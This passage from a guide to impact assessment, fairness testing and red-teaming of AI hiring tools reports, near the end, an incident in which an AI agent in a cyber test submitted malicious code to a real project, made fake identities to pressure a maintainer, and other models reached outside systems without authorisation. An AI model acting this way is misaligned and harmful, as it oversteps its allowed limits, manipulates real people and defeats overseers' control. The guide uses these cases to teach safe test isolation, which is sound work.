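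In 2023, Zana Buçinca and colleagues presented AHA!, a tool for anticipating the harms of a planned AI system. It takes a description of the system and combines each affected group with common ways AI goes wrong. Each combination becomes a short, unfinished story, which crowd workers and a language model complete with possible harms. The researchers collected 4,113 harms for five planned systems. Crowd workers and the model together produced more varied harms than either did alone. Nine responsible AI professionals who saw the results found harms they thought they would have missed, but some worried about the effort of reviewing so many. Each system had more than 800 harms on average, and reviewing them at one minute each would take about 14 hours.

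Farsight, a tool that Zijie Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, helps developers consider possible harms while they are still writing the prompt for an application. It shows them news reports of related AI incidents. It also uses a language model to suggest possible uses, affected people and harms, and developers can edit these suggestions. In a study with 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight, and they rated it as more useful than existing resources.

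AHA! and Farsight help reviewers think of a wider range of harms. They help less with local facts, such as recruiters who stop reading halfway down a list, unless someone types those facts in. They also give no evidence of how likely a suggested harm is. RiskRAG, a 2025 tool from Pooja Rao and colleagues, partly addresses this by drafting risk reports from existing model cards and records of real incidents, so that a reviewer has something to check. The studies of AHA! and Farsight measured ideas and opinions, and neither showed that a released product became safer. Today's language models are much stronger than the ones in these studies and can surely write longer and more plausible lists, but people still have to decide which harms matter.

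It seems best for the employer's staff to write their own list first and then use a model to look for gaps. If they start from the model's list, they may do little more than tick it off.

### Rating severity and likelihood

A team can't treat fifty harms as equally urgent. Microsoft's form has no place to rank them, so this is where Mantelero's method is most useful. He rates the risk to each right separately, using four judgements:

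- **Probability:** how likely the adverse outcome is.
- **Exposure:** how much of the potentially affected group it could reach.
- **Gravity:** how seriously it would restrict the right, with attention to vulnerable or dependent people.
- **Effort:** how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects.

Probability and exposure determine likelihood, while gravity and effort determine severity. Mantelero uses words such as low, medium, high and very high because discrimination can't be measured like a physical quantity. Estimates of likelihood should rest on comparable past cases, simulations and scenarios. Estimates of severity depend more on legal analysis, including how courts have treated similar restrictions.

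Exposure is easy to get wrong because the result depends on whom the team counts. Suppose that 500 of the assistant's 50,000 conversations a year are about adjustments, and that it gives a wrong answer in ten of them. The failure rate is 0.02% across all conversations, which most people would call negligible, but 2% among the applicants who asked about adjustments. Mantelero's definition supports using the second figure, because exposure concerns the people at risk rather than the whole population.

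He also refuses to merge the ratings into one overall index. A credit-scoring system that discriminates is not acceptable just because it protects personal data well. If two rights conflict, a company may have to weigh them against each other, but only after assessing the effect on each.

Many assessments list a risk's likelihood as "low" without any supporting evidence. Staff should record the evidence beside every rating, such as a test result, a record of complaints or an incident at another company. If there is no evidence, they should write "unknown" and treat the likelihood as high until somebody has checked. This will sometimes exaggerate a risk, but it gives the team a reason to run the test.

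### Canada's score, and what it leaves out

Canada's tool does the rating by arithmetic. In the version of 28 May 2026, the questions and points are as follows:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
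| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The department then works out its impact level in four steps:

1. It adds up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
2. It adds up the mitigation points.
3. If the mitigation points come to less than 80% of the maximum, the current score equals the raw score. If they reach 80% or more, the department deducts 15% from the raw score.
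4. It converts the current score to a percentage and reads off the level: Level I (little to no impact) up to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76%.

Suppose a system has a raw score of 90. The department needs 62 mitigation points for the deduction, because 80% of 77 is 61.6. With 61 points or fewer, the current score stays at 90, which is 53% of 169, and the system is at Level III. With 62 points, the current score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II.

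The level determines the type of peer review and the amount of human involvement. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps officials manage claim recalculations show a raw score of 30, with 29 mitigation points. Those points did not reduce the score, so the current score was also 30. This put the system at Level I, where the department did not have to arrange a peer review or notify the people affected.

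A fixed formula ties the safeguards to the risk, so a department can't quietly negotiate them, and anyone can recompute a published result. But a single total leaves out a lot.

The total doesn't show where the points came from. Data questions carry up to 55 points and impact questions up to 52, so a system that uses sensitive data for a minor decision can score the same as one that uses ordinary data for a life-changing decision. Mantelero rejects this kind of offsetting. He also objects that the Canadian questions concern the general effects of automating a decision, when a rights assessment should look for harm from faults in the system's design, operation or context. He doubts that any questionnaire can capture context without expert analysis.

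A bigger problem is that departments must choose the lowest-scoring option for any question they can't answer, so a system looks safer the less the department knows about it. The algorithm and data questions account for 70 of the 169 risk points. The employer in the hiring case would have to ask its vendor about these subjects, and if the vendor didn't answer, the employer's risk score would be lower.

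Departments also answer the questions themselves. In *AI Governance on the Ground*, a World Privacy Forum article, Kaye (2024) notes this reliance on self-assessment and warns that people may misread such scores. Two officials who oversee the tool, interviewed for the article, said that assessments had improved since 2019 and are better when legal and subject experts work on them alongside IT staff. By August 2024, departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them for immigration systems.

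One of those immigration cases shows how much more useful a detailed account can be than a total score out of 169. The immigration department also published its analysis of effects by gender and age for a tool that sorts applications to a youth work programme. Kaye reports that the document helped immigration lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants.

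### From harm to measure to owner

Each serious harm needs a mitigation measure and one person responsible for carrying it out. Otherwise, a line such as "recruiters will exercise appropriate oversight" can stay in the file for years without anyone acting on it. Microsoft's summary table has columns for the harm, the matching internal requirement and first ideas for mitigation, but none for an owner or a deadline. Microsoft's separate *RAI Assessment Template* comes closer, because it is meant to help teams turn findings into items on their work list.

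The employer's entries for its two most serious harms could look like this:

| | Ranking model | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | Older applicants | Disabled applicants who ask about adjustments |
| Harm | The model ranks them below equally qualified younger applicants, and recruiters stop reading before they reach them | The assistant wrongly tells them that they can't have extra time in a test, so they withdraw or take the test without it |
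| Severity | High: they lose the chance of a job and can't tell why | High: easy to correct before the test, very hard afterwards |
| Likelihood | Unknown, so treated as high | Unknown, so treated as high |
| Evidence to collect | Comparison of last year's rankings by age group | Red-team attempts on questions about adjustments |
| Measure | Recruiters read every application until the comparison is done; the ranking stays off if it shows an unexplained gap | Text approved by the legal team replaces generated answers about adjustments and includes a person's contact details |
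| Owner | Head of recruitment | Manager of the careers website |
| Deadline | Reading starts now; comparison by 31 January 2027 | 18 December 2026 |

The real file should give the owners' names as well as their job titles. Each owner also needs the authority to carry out the measure. A privacy lawyer could write both entries but could not tell recruiters to read every application, so the head of recruitment owns that measure.

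Testing the ranking model for age bias helps applicants only if someone acts on the result. The entry for this measure therefore also states what recruiters will do until the result is known and what will happen if it is bad. The full reading takes about 28 hours a month, at the earlier estimate of five minutes per application.

Mantelero sets an even stricter standard for human rights assessments, counting only measures that make the harm less likely, because softening the consequences would mean accepting some violation of the right. The approved text about adjustments counts, but an apology and a second test for applicants who received wrong information would not. The employer should still offer both.

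### The report and the decision

The person making the decision has to be able to understand the impact assessment. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), Bogucka and colleagues developed a five-part template centred on the system's intended use and meant to serve both developers and compliance staff. They drew on recent regulatory frameworks and existing assessments, and designed the template with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. They then filled it in for an AI meeting assistant at a large technology company and had 8 practitioners and 5 compliance experts rate the report against a baseline.

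The evaluators found that the template provided the information an impact assessment needs, and they expected it to be useful during design as well as for compliance before release. These results are encouraging, but there were only 13 evaluators. The descriptions of the eight practitioners also closely match those of eight people who had helped with the design, so they may have seen the template before. Bogucka and colleagues asked for opinions on a finished report, so their study does not show whether such a report leads to better decisions.

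The decision can be to go ahead, go ahead on conditions, postpone or stop. Microsoft's sign-off page doesn't list these options. On that page, reviewers confirm that the document benefited from different kinds of expertise, and the product manager at least checks that it is complete. A complete assessment can still describe a system that nobody should release, so the employer should add a line for the decision, the reason and the name of the person who made it. Preferably, someone other than the person who chose the system should decide. If the employer can't reduce a high risk to personal data, the GDPR also requires it to consult the data protection authority before the processing starts.

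In the hiring case, it makes sense for the employer to keep using the assistant, provided the approved text is in place by 18 December, and to postpone using the ranking model. Recruiters go back to reading every application, and the employer decides about the model once the age comparison is available.

### What reopens the file

An assessment describes a system on a certain date, and both of the employer's systems will change. ISO/IEC recommends assessment throughout a system's life. Under the ISO/IEC draft, an organisation should consider a new assessment when there are changes in the system's intended use, users, data, type or performance, in the place or sector where the organisation works, or in the law, contracts or internal policies. The organisation should do the new assessment before it makes the change.

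That is difficult for a company that buys its models, because the vendor decides when to update them. The employer needs contracts that oblige both the vendor and the supplier of the language model behind the assistant to announce updates in advance. Microsoft's yearly review is a useful backstop because it catches changes that nobody reported.

The employer's own list could be short: a new version of either model, a new country or language, a complaint about age or disability, recruiters using the ranking in a new way, and any test result that contradicts a rating in the file. The first test result for the ranking model should arrive by the end of January, once the employer has compared last year's rankings by age.

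## Testing a model for unequal results between groups

The employer's comparison of rankings by age, due by 31 January, is a fairness test. The tester divides applicants into groups, works out a result for each group and compares the results. The arithmetic takes minutes, but the tester first has to choose the decision to examine, the groups, the measure and the data, in that order. It is best to decide how to compare the groups, what size of gap matters and how to respond to a gap before anyone sees the figures, because people who have already seen a gap tend to find reasons why it is acceptable.

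Toolkits mainly help with the arithmetic. In Fairlearn, the tester supplies the model's decisions, each person's group and, for some measures, the correct answers. The software returns a rate for each group and a single figure for the gap between groups. IBM's AI Fairness 360 is broader. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, report that it has more than 71 measures of bias and nine methods for reducing it. They also report that IBM advises using the toolkit only for allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined groups.

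### From a ranking to a selection rate

A ranking model orders people without accepting or rejecting them, so the tester first has to find the rank below which people are disadvantaged. In the hiring case, that is where recruiters stop reading. Suppose that last year they read the 928 highest-ranked of the 4,000 applications. An applicant counts as "advanced" if the model ranked them high enough to be read. The test is worth repeating with a higher and a lower cut-off, since a gap at one point in a ranking can disappear at another.

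The groups to compare should come from the impact assessment, which named older and disabled applicants. The figures below compare applicants by sex and ethnic origin, for which New York City's bias audit law requires impact ratios. The age comparison uses the same formulas.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Value if groups are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate difference | Highest selection rate − lowest selection rate, where selection rate = people advanced ÷ people who applied | 0 |
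| Impact ratio | One group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often | 1 |
| Equal opportunity difference | Highest true positive rate − lowest true positive rate, where true positive rate = qualified people advanced ÷ all qualified people | 0 |

The difference between two groups' selection rates and the ratio of those rates can give opposite impressions of how unequal the results are. Rates of 2% and 1% are one percentage point apart and have a ratio of 0.50, while rates of 90% and 72% are 18 points apart but have a ratio of 0.80, which is closer to equal. A test report should therefore give both measures and the number of people in each group.

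Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it also compares false positive rates, the share of unqualified people whom the model advances. Fairlearn calculates the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates and returns the larger one.

### Why the measures conflict

In this example, groups A and B each have 100 applicants. In group A, 50 are qualified, and in group B, 20 are. The table shows what three models would do.

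| Model | Advanced from A | Advanced from B | Impact ratio | Qualified people advanced (A, B) | Qualified share of those advanced (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advances exactly the qualified people | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Advances the best 35 from each group | 35 | 35 | 1.00 | 70%, 100% | 100%, 57% |
| Advances 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people | 50 | 32 | 0.64 | 80%, 80% | 80%, 50% |

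The first model makes no mistakes and has by far the worst impact ratio. The second has a perfect ratio, but it turns away 15 qualified people from group A and advances 15 unqualified people from group B. The third makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but the groups still differ in their selection rates and in the chance that an advanced applicant is qualified.

Better engineering can't remove this conflict. If *q* is the share of a group that is qualified, then:

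selection rate = *q* × true positive rate + (1 − *q*) × false positive rate

When both groups have the same true and false positive rates, subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives:

selection-rate difference = (*q* of A − *q* of B) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For the third model, this is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which is the gap between 50% and 32%. The gap is zero only if the groups are equally qualified, or if the model advances qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless. In a related result, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2017 that when groups differ in the rate of the predicted outcome, a score can't both mean the same thing and have equally large errors in every group, unless it predicts perfectly.

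When a model scores applicants, it matters whether a score means the same thing in every group, a property called calibration. According to *seeBias* (2025), AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn do not directly include calibration checks, so a tester may have to add one.

The choice between measures depends largely on whether the employer can trust its record of who is qualified. If managers used to underrate group B, the figure of 20 may be too low, and a model that reproduces their judgements would score perfectly on equal opportunity. *Common fairness metrics*, in Fairlearn's user guide, suggests comparing selection rates when the data are known to be biased. It suggests using equal opportunity when the historical data are useful and missing a good candidate does much more harm than advancing a poor one.

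The employer has a more basic problem, because it has no record of how rejected applicants would have done in the job. It can calculate selection rates straight away, but to test for equal opportunity, someone must first judge which applicants were qualified.

### Men and women in the hiring case

The model advanced 600 of 2,400 men (25%) and 328 of 1,600 women (20.5%). The difference is 4.5 percentage points, and the impact ratio is 20.5 ÷ 25 = 0.82.

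The usual test is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). The model passes because its ratio is 0.82, above the 0.8 threshold.

The next step is to ask how easily chance could produce such a gap. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance if men and women had the same probability of being advanced. With *p* as the overall selection rate (928 ÷ 4,000 = 0.232), it is:

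√[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/2,400 + 1/1,600)] = 0.0136, or 1.36 percentage points

The 4.5-point gap is therefore about 3.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 1,000 tests. DCI Consulting (2010) lists this calculation, with a threshold of two standard errors, as one of the two most common significance tests for adverse impact. The other is Fisher's exact test, which is safer for small groups.

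The model passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap is almost certainly not due to chance. Under the EEOC text, a difference that passes the rule can still be adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. In practical terms, the model would have advanced 400 women at the men's rate instead of 328, so 72 more women would have had their applications read.

The result justifies an investigation, but it does not show that the model treats equally qualified men and women differently, because they may have applied for different jobs. For example, 1,800 of the men and 800 of the women might have applied for technical posts, where the model advanced 29.5% of each sex, and the remaining 600 men and 800 women for office posts, where it advanced 11.5% of each. The model would still have advanced 600 men and 328 women in total. Fairlearn's guide describes a real case from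 1973, when the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than men to its graduate schools, largely because women applied to more competitive departments. Only four of 85 departments showed bias against women, and six showed bias against men.

If the gap remains within each type of post, the employer can test equal opportunity with a blind review. Recruiters who can't see the applicant's ranking, name or sex read a random sample of 400 men's and 400 women's applications and mark who is qualified. At five minutes each, this takes about 67 hours. They might find 120 qualified people of each sex, of whom the model had advanced 84 men (70%) and 66 women (55%). That 15-point gap is 2.4 standard errors and would be much stronger evidence against the model, because the employer's own recruiters consider these people qualified. The recruiters' judgement could be biased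 too, so at least two of them should read some of the same applications and compare their answers.

### A small ethnic group

The largest ethnic group in the hiring case also has 2,400 applicants. The model advanced 600 of them (25%), and no group has a higher selection rate. In a much smaller group, the model advanced 7 of 40 (17.5%). The smaller group's impact ratio is therefore 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule.

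However, the standard error is now 6.9 percentage points, so the 7.5-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap this large more than a quarter of the time. If the model had advanced one more person from the group, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the model would have passed.

The employer can't conclude from this whether the model disadvantages the group. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 19 points below the largest group's rate to about 4 points above it, so the data are compatible with both severe discrimination and none. People often change "not statistically significant" to "no bias found" when they summarize results, which would be wrong here.

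When the numbers are small, the EEOC text suggests looking at a longer period or at how the same procedure performed elsewhere in similar circumstances. If the rates stayed the same, the employer would need more than three years of applications for the gap to reach two standard errors, and the vendor would probably have changed the model by then. The vendor may be able to pool results from several customers. Meanwhile, a recruiter can read the 33 applications that the model did not advance in less than three hours, which may reveal more than another statistical test.

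### What is left of the four-fifths rule

Fairlearn's guide says the four-fifths rule has no validity outside US federal employment law, and that even there a violation does not prove illegal discrimination. The EEOC text explicitly excludes age and disability, the two subjects that most concern the employer. A ratio above 0.80 in the January comparison would therefore not satisfy any official rule.

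The rule is now losing its official basis. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact (unequal outcomes regardless of intent) were unconstitutional. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported on 9 December that the commission had approved a final rule withdrawing the guidelines on employee selection. According to the National Law Review, the government's regulatory agenda had projected that the withdrawal would take effect in January 2027, and other agencies may continue to apply the guidelines.

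Employers still have reasons to do the calculation. Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, still prohibits disparate impact, as the National Law Review noted after the EEOC removed its guidance on AI hiring tools from its website. Experts quoted in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) advised employers to keep doing adverse-impact analysis. The ratio also remains part of New York City's law.

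For its own purposes, the employer could investigate any gap that exceeds two standard errors or has a ratio below 0.80. It would then investigate both examples above, the first because the gap is unlikely to be due to chance and the second because the gap could be large.

### Intersecting groups and missing data

A model can treat women and men equally on average, and two ethnic groups equally on average, while disadvantaging women in one of those groups. For example, with four subgroups of 1,000 people each, a model might advance 30% of the men and 20% of the women in one ethnic group, and 20% of the men and 30% of the women in the other. The overall rate is then 25% for each sex and each ethnic group, but the impact ratio between the subgroups is 0.67 (20% divided by 30%).

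Testers should therefore check combinations, but the subgroups quickly become small. Two sexes, seven ethnic groups and three age bands make 42 subgroups, with an average of 95 applicants each. More comparisons also mean more false alarms. In 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, which raises the threshold for 20 comparisons from about two standard errors to three. The gap between men and women exceeds even that threshold. The correction also makes it harder to detect harm to small groups, so it seems better to apply it when drawing conclusions in the report than when deciding which applications to read.

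Employers often don't know which group each applicant belongs to. The most accurate way to find out is to ask applicants in a voluntary form that recruiters can't see, but some won't answer. If ten more members of the small ethnic group had left the question blank, the model might have advanced none of them or all ten. The group's selection rate could therefore range from 14% (7 of 50) to 34% (17 of 50), compared with 25% for the largest group. Calculating both extremes shows whether the missing answers could change the conclusion.

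Some testers infer ethnic origin from surnames and postcodes, or age from the year of a first degree. Random mistakes in these guesses usually make a gap between groups look smaller. If a fifth of the people assigned to the small group really belonged to the largest one, its measured selection rate would be about 19% instead of 17.5%, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.76. Guessing someone's ethnic origin also creates sensitive data about them, so an employer in the EU should check first that Article 4a of the AI Act and the GDPR allow it.

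Not collecting data does not protect an employer, because under the EEOC text agencies could infer adverse impact on a group if the employer failed to keep the required records and the group was underrepresented in the job. The commission voted on 8 December 2026 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Those reports covered employees, so the vote does not prevent a company from keeping figures on its applicants.

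### Finding the cause and responding

If a gap remains after these checks, the employer has to find the cause. It can't use most of the repair methods in AI Fairness 360, because the vendor controls the training data and the model. It can ask the vendor which inputs matter most, move the cut-off, have recruiters read more applications, or leave the ranking turned off, which it has already decided to do if the age gap is unexplained.

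Vendors often answer such questions with a chart from an explanation tool such as SHAP. SHAP takes the difference between one applicant's score and the model's average prediction and divides it among the inputs. For example, years of experience might add 8 points and a career gap might subtract 5. The chart describes how the model uses its inputs, but it does not show that a career gap makes someone worse at the job. If the model never receives applicants' sex, SHAP can't attribute any part of the score to sex, even when career gaps carry much of the same information.

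Even specialists misread these charts. In a 2020 study, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and another explanation tool to look for common problems with data and models, then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The employer should ask the vendor for the selection rates as well as the chart, and for a written explanation of what one bar means.

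### How people misuse fairness toolkits

Deng and colleagues' 2022 study was the first to watch practitioners try fairness toolkits on a realistic task. Eleven people from industry built a model to decide which school students needed tutoring, then spent about half an hour exploring Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 before using one of them. All had encountered fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit. The researchers also surveyed 56 practitioners. They found misuse, which they attributed largely to organisations allowing little time for fairness work. Participants also wanted help relating the measures to the actual problem and explaining results to non-technical colleagues. Because the eleven were first-time users, the findings are more relevant to learning a toolkit than to routine use.

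Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, gave 30 practitioners a modelling task and found that toolkits could improve or worsen their practice. A toolkit can prompt developers to compare groups for the first time, but it can also encourage them to stop once the fairness measure looks acceptable, without considering harms it leaves out. In the hiring case, an impact ratio of 1.00 would not show whether the employer should rank applicants by machine at all.

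Toolkits have since become more common, but recent studies suggest that many teams still don't measure fairness directly. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study of 26 practitioners, at most three used explicit fairness measures, while eleven relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. That is a serious mistake, because a model can be 95% accurate overall and fail most of a group that makes up 4% of applicants. Balayn's *Harmful Impacts of ML* (2025) also found that developers' concerns and practices followed no common standard.

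*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant recent evidence because its participants resemble the people who would read the employer's results. The researchers worked with human resources (HR) experts to design a fairness dashboard for a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They filled the dashboard with invented data containing known biases, and had 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers use it for about 17 minutes.

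Of the 70 participants, 42 (60%) correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic they had chosen. Fourteen gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. A 60% success rate is not high, given that the dashboard displays each group's scores. The median score on a test of understanding was 43.2% after the tasks, barely above the 39.6% before them, and HR employees did no better than job seekers. How well participants thought they understood the dashboard correlated more strongly with their familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26).

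The impact ratio is easy to get backwards. Verheyden and colleagues define it so that values below 0.8 suggest discrimination, but later describe a high ratio as a sign of unfairness. Testers should state in words which group did worse and by how many people. Before the head of recruitment decides about the ranking model, someone could also ask whether a ratio of 0.70 is better or worse than 0.82, and why 0.82 may be more reliable evidence of a problem.

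Researchers do not yet know how often misuse leads to a bad decision. Only two of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' 2026 review ran controlled experiments, and most relied on interviews. The review also found that toolkits are still poorly adapted to particular applications and ways of working.

### Paired tests for language models

To test the chat assistant, a tester can send the same question twice and change only a name or a trait, for example from "I am 29" to "I am 58". A grader (a person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure) then judges both replies without knowing which version of the question each one answers. Selection rates don't work for this assistant because it doesn't select anyone and applicants ask it different things.

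Suppose the employer does this with 400 questions. Both replies are correct in 360 pairs and both are wrong in 10. Only the reply to the older applicant is wrong in 22 pairs, and only the reply to the younger one is wrong in 8. The error rates are therefore 8% for older applicants and 4.5% for younger ones. The test uses only the 30 pairs in which one reply was correct and the other wrong, because the other 370 give no information about the difference. The difference is (22 − 8) ÷ √30, or about 2.6 standard errors, so the assistant probably answers older applicants less accurately on these questions.

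A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so the tester should send some identical pairs as well, to see how often the replies differ. If they also differ in 30 of 400 identical pairs, the number of differing replies in the original test is just noise, though the imbalance of 22 to 8 still matters. One name can suggest ethnic origin, age and social class at once, so it is better to use many names for each group than to let the result depend on one.

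Some replies should differ between versions of a prompt. For example, an applicant who mentions dyslexia should be told about extra time. The grader therefore needs a description of a correct answer for each version, because checking whether the two replies match isn't enough.

Paired tests also work on the ranking model if the vendor lets the employer submit altered CVs. The dashboard in Verheyden and colleagues' study includes a similar measure, the share of candidates whose recommendation would change if a sensitive characteristic were switched. The tester should also record the direction of each change, because moving ten women up and ten down is a different problem from moving twenty down.

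A model can pass a paired test and still treat groups unequally. If the model ignores names, changing "Peter" to "Petra" will never alter a ranking, but women could still do worse because of career gaps or part-time work. The employer therefore also needs to compare selection rates. For the assistant, a paired test can find unequal answers only to questions the tester thought to ask.

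## Red-teaming an AI product

The employer's impact assessment calls for red-teaming the chat assistant's answers about adjustments, such as extra time in a test. Red-teamers adapt their questions to the assistant's replies, which a fixed list of test questions cannot do. If a reply sounds unsure, they rephrase the question, add a detail or argue. This can reveal failures that nobody had listed, but it makes the results harder to count and compare.

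The work has nine steps:

1. Choose the harms to look for.
2. Write down what counts as a failure.
3. Pick the testers.
4. Isolate the test environment.
5. Probe the system.
6. Grade the replies.
7. Rank the failures.
8. Fix them.
9. Test again.

Some of the most practical advice comes from *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team carried out between 2021 and October 2024. The paper reports what the team concluded from experience, without a controlled study to measure how much each practice helped.

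### Choosing harms and defining a failure

Bullwinkel and colleagues start from a potential harm and work backwards to how someone could cause it, because this makes the findings more likely to matter in practice. They choose which harms to test for by asking what the system can do and where people use it. A model that summarises patient records deserves more attention than the same model used for creative writing.

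Besides asking about adjustments, the employer's team could ask the assistant whether it is human, since applicants must know that they are talking to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a benchmark for this, RealityTest, in June 2026. It covers five languages and draws on how real users ask the question.

The team then decides which users to imitate. Most safety research assumes a hostile user, but Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident. For the employer, an applicant who asks about dyslexia and gets a wrong answer is a bigger problem than a prankster who gets the assistant to swear. The team should therefore make most of its attempts as ordinary applicants and count the hostile attempts separately.

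Without a written definition of a failure, testers will disagree about borderline replies. The employer could sort replies into three groups:

- **Failure:** a wrong statement that an adjustment is unavailable, an invented condition or deadline, or wording that discourages a request.
- **Unhelpful:** no answer and no person to contact.
- **Acceptable:** a correct answer, or a referral to a named person.

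The "unhelpful" group prevents refusals from automatically counting as safe. Many red-team studies concern jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) notes that most of these studies count any refusal as safe, and that researchers increasingly question this. If the assistant refused every question about adjustments, it would have no failures under that rule, but disabled applicants would learn nothing from it.

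### Picking and protecting the testers

The choice of testers affects which harms a red team finds. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six published exercises, on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and early versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to whatever harm was easiest to produce. Subject experts had more time and explored risks in more detail, but whoever selects the experts influences which risks they examine.

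The best team for the employer seems to be a mix of a recruiter who knows what applicants ask, a paid tester from a disability organisation, and an outside tester with red-teaming experience. Assigning each tester a different subject stops all three from pursuing the easiest one. At three minutes per attempt, 200 attempts take ten hours. Someone from the legal team should settle borderline cases, because a confident but wrong answer about employment law can look right to everyone else.

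The team should also test every language the careers page offers. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals carried over surprisingly well from the English safety training. This is reassuring about offensive content, but it is little evidence that the assistant gives the right rules on adjustments in each country.

Red-teaming can also harm the testers. Park and colleagues point out that testers read harmful content and sometimes have to invent it. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise giving testers mental health support and a way to disengage when they need to. Most replies from a recruitment assistant will be mild, but a disabled tester could spend hours reading refusals of support that they have had to fight for in real life. The employer should describe the subjects in advance, keep sessions short and let anyone stop or swap subjects without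 giving a reason.

### Isolating the test environment

A test can harm real people if the AI system can act outside the test environment. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a serious case from July 2026. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents in a simulated network 122 times, with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), that model took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

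In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, so the model had not broken out of a sealed environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the task instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI had no live monitoring designed for this test. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

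Testers can't rely on the model to recognise what is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. In its October account of the incident, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

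Staff also have to check that the test environment is actually isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases but missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth.

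AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume by early October, after staff had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how they design tests. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials and a shutdown procedure that staff have tested. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

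The employer's assistant only answers questions, so it can do far less damage than an agent with internet access. A few precautions are enough for now:

- Test a copy that contains invented applicants and has no connection to the live applicant database or outgoing email.
- Before starting, try to reach the live systems from the copy, to confirm that the connection is closed.
- Name one person who can stop the test, and have them try it once.
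- Get written permission from the language model's supplier, whose terms may prohibit deliberate attacks.

If the assistant later gains the ability to book interviews or change applicants' records, the employer will need stricter isolation.

### What software can automate

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. They also recommend attacking the whole product, because many weaknesses lie outside the model. In one video-processing application, their team found a serious security flaw in an outdated software component. The employer should likewise test both the language model on its own and the complete assistant that applicants use, including its filters and approved texts.

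Four open-source tools cover different parts of the work:

| Tool | Original developer | What it automates |
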